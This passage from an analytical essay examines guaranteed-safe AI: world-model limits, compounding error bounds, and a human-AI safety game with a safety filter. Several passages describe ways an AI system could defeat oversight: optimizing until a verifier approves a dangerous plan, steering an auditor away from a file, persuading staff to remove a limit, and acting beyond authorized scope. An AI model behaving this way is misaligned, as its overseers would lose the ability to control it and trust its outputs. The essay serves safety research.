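Developers could avoid this by having the system return any plan that passes, though it would perform somewhat worse. Otherwise they need very good limits. The paper concedes this, citing Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) and saying that a specification may need to be highly accurate for a system that plans well. The claim about relieving pressure is therefore right about the specification itself, which gives the system no reason to go beyond what it requires, but other objectives can still push the system into any gap the specification leaves.

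That pressure can also exploit errors in the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on machine-learned models, notes that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a world model mistakes one dangerous plan in a hundred for a safe one. If an AI system submits 100 dangerous plans and the model's errors are independent, the chance that the verifier approves at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, since the system may simply be searching for high performance and submitting whatever scores well.

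### Whether the world can be modeled well enough

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticizes the proposal's reliance on world models. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the most important threats come from the physical world. For example, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check that the lander software for its Perseverance Mars rover would not fail because of its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 percent to 40.

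Biology is harder to simulate. The guaranteed-safe AI paper gives the example of a system that checks whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that a precise answer would require simulating the human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need initial data about a particular body. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

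Modeling society raises a different problem. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, a modeler would have to know who will read it and where, and would need a definition of misinformation that covers a genuine photograph shown out of context.

A reader objected in the comments that Dickson had attacked a weaker version of the proposal. The paper also suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower claim. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it does so would not require simulating a body. The objection is fair, but the paper also contains the ambitious example, and a list of known pathogens offers little protection against a new one.

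Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the charge that they ignore uncertainty. They reply that a world model should represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor, and should overstate the range of possible effects where feasible. This answers the charge, but it may leave little to guarantee. For example, a DNA synthesizer that treats every unfamiliar sequence as a possible pathogen is safe but of little use to someone developing a new vaccine.

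They also argue that the most worrying scenarios assume an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If a system can predict the world that well, an accurate enough world model must be possible. However, a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, not only the one plan whose results an attacker must predict accurately to succeed. The attacker's model might also be a neural network that nobody can inspect, which would limit its use to an auditor.

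Their last reply is that every method for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, as it was in aviation, where anyone can dispute the five-second pilot delay assumed in the ACAS X proofs. But the explicit assumptions may still be false, and people may not be able to write all of them down.

The dispute is partly about what "guarantee" means. Dickson criticizes claims of a zero failure rate but would find rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable. The paper's definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure, which is a weaker claim than a zero failure rate and a stronger one than a rough estimate, but still depends on the model.

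### Designing things so that proofs are possible

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied to Dickson in the comments on the essay. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software or machines, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He expected AI systems to produce such designs, with proofs, quickly and cheaply. He also thought physicists already have a complete formal account of everyday phenomena that engineers can base their models on.

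Another commenter doubted the last point. He wrote that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics and rely on measurements to decide which simplifications work. Refinery engineers, for example, fit step responses to data from the running plant. Their models are useful, but nobody has tested them far outside the conditions the engineers measured.

A more serious difficulty was that proving a program won't harm anything else requires a model of everything else, whereas proving that it resists attack requires a model of only the program and the inputs it might receive. A commenter described a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. The proof could rule this out only if it included the server's code. He expected the problem to be much harder with living things in place of servers.

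Omohundro said, in answer to a related question, that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attack, including the hardware on which AI runs. Verified hardware could, for example, limit how much computing power an AI system uses. This goal avoids much of the modeling problem because engineers choose how the hardware works. Another commenter pointed out that it also leaves out some of the danger, since a hostile AI system might build its own equipment elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

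Later critics have raised both practical and theoretical objections. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that the biology in some proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology." The speaker broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental. He reports that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system check the meaning of its own behavior are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

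Young's result describes the worst case, and engineers often work on problems that are intractable in the worst case. The integer programs used in Boston's bus routing belong to a class of problems at least as hard as Young's, and reactive synthesis became practical once researchers restricted the specifications. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem also has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding it is slow, and guaranteed-safe AI relies on this difference. The doubts about models are more damaging, because faster computers do not supply missing facts about people or cells.

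### What small errors add up to

The paper's lower bound on the probability of safety, (1 − ε)^n, is about 0.37 for an error rate ε of 0.001 per step and n = 1,000 steps. The actual probability may be much higher because many model errors do no harm. To keep the bound at 99 percent over 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the system could run for only about ten steps before the bound fell below 99 percent.

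The multiplication assumes that each step has at most a 0.001 chance of error, given that the model has been right so far. If the modelers know only the average chance of error at each step, the errors might never coincide, and the guaranteed minimum chance of avoiding every error is then 1 − nε = 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0. If instead a single mistake would affect every step, as when a modeler leaves out a whole disease, the chance of avoiding it is 99.9 percent however long the system runs. The simulation of lung allocation had an error of this kind from the start.

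The value of ε also has to hold in the situations the AI system creates. An estimate based on ordinary operation may be misleading, because an optimizer can steer the system into unusual situations where the model is too optimistic.

Verifying the system again every ten steps helps if people measure what happened and correct the model in between. Without those corrections, a hundred periods with a bound of 99 percent each still give 37 percent overall. If monitoring catches nine in ten errors before they cause harm, the effective rate falls to 0.0001 per step and the bound over 1,000 steps rises to about 90 percent. MPC can measure and correct every minute because a refinery's thermometers soon show whether a prediction was right, but no equally quick instrument measures how a chatbot's advice affects a person's finances.

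### Including the user in the system

Some control researchers think a safety guarantee for AI is meaningless if the model behind it leaves people out. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that nobody can judge an AI system's output in isolation, because the harm depends on how a person responds to it over time. For example, an instruction that is safe for a cook may be dangerous for a child.

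They treat a person's values as the objective and a person's needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as hard constraints. The state of the system includes the outside world, the AI system's internal state z and the person's beliefs and intentions, which the AI system cannot observe. It therefore keeps a set of actions that the person might take, given what it knows. A function ℓ(z) measures how far the situation is from one that the AI system counts as a failure, and is negative if it has failed. The value of a starting point is

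V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviors, of the lowest ℓ(z) ever reached

If V is zero or more, the AI system can stay safe whatever the person does within the set. This is the same kind of game as in reactive synthesis, with the person as the environment.

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food in a microwave. If the chatbot suggests a bowl, the child may choose a metal one, so the worst outcome is a failure. If it specifies a microwave-safe bowl and the analysis considers only children who follow instructions, the worst outcome is safe. But if the analysis also includes children who ignore what they read, one of them may still use metal, so no answer guarantees a safe outcome. The ACAS X proofs had the same limit and had to assume a pilot who follows instructions.

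Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter based on this game, with a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for when to intervene. They prove that if the monitor accepts the starting state, the filtered system never enters a state defined as a failure, whatever the main AI does and however the person behaves within the set. The set can change as the chatbot learns about its user, which allows less caution than using one set for everyone. But this learning can also make the filter fail, since a chatbot that mistakes a child for an adult will exclude things a child might do.

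Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish states in which a person is harmed from states in which the AI system infers possible harm, and the theorem covers only the second group. They acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark. In that case, the guarantee still formally holds even though the person is harmed.

To recognize harm, they would combine rules set by society, direct feedback from users, needs inferred from a user's behavior, and the common sense that AI models pick up in training. They acknowledge that their evidence for this common sense is anecdotal. GPT-4 identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, and in a conversation about popcorn it noted that the bowl and plate might not be microwave-safe. They also suggest using language models to simulate how people might respond.

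A model is a promising source of knowledge that would be hard to write down by hand, but using it to check its own actions makes the check less independent. Wang and colleagues warn that when a model both chooses and evaluates actions, shared data and internal representations can make both parts fail together. If a chatbot doesn't know that a mixture of cleaning products is poisonous, it may recommend the mixture, and a filter built on the same knowledge may let the recommendation through.

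Even so, there is a strong case for modeling people's responses wherever the harm depends on those responses. The ACAS X simulations showed how much protection designers can lose by assuming a perfectly predictable pilot. Kumar and Garrabrant advise avoiding human models, which is easier for an AI system that designs a machine part than for one that gives medical advice.

### Whether knowledge of people changes the problem

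In Bajcsy and Fisac's game, the AI system chooses its words by working out how a listener might respond. With a different objective, the same calculation that steers a child away from a metal bowl could steer an auditor away from a file. Dantzig's diet program could not have steered his wife Anne this way, because it did not model how she would respond.

This can be seen as a difference of degree. The solver for ACAS X had a model of the pilot, and its solution exploited his confusion. Airlines also model how customers choose. The robot that leaned on the door kept the caretaker from opening it without any model of her mind. Knowledge of people is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of failure. The system needs actions that affect the person, and using them must help it meet its objective.

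Control systems and advanced AI differ more sharply in what engineers can check. The pilot models in the published version of ACAS X consist of a few probabilities, and its possible advisories fit on a short list. An engineer can read both and confirm that no plan works by influencing the analysts who set the penalties. A language model has no comparable list of the people it has information about, so an engineer cannot find the auditor's entry and delete it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that extracting what an AI system "believes" is difficult when its workings are opaque. The list of permitted actions may also be unreliable, since some AI agents tested in 2026 acted outside the scope their developers had authorized.

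An AI system might persuade someone on the staff to remove a limit on it. A verifier could try to cover this risk by treating every message to the staff as an action and allowing for any response. The guarantee would then have to hold even if the persuasion worked. Few useful systems would pass unless the limits were in hardware that no single employee could change, which is close to what Omohundro has in mind.

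Developers could also restrict what the system can send. Rosenthal's language model could change only two target compositions, and a fixed program checked both. If the model's written reasons never reach the operators, it has little opportunity to persuade them. That arrangement suits a distillation column, but a system that gives medical or legal advice has to explain itself to people.
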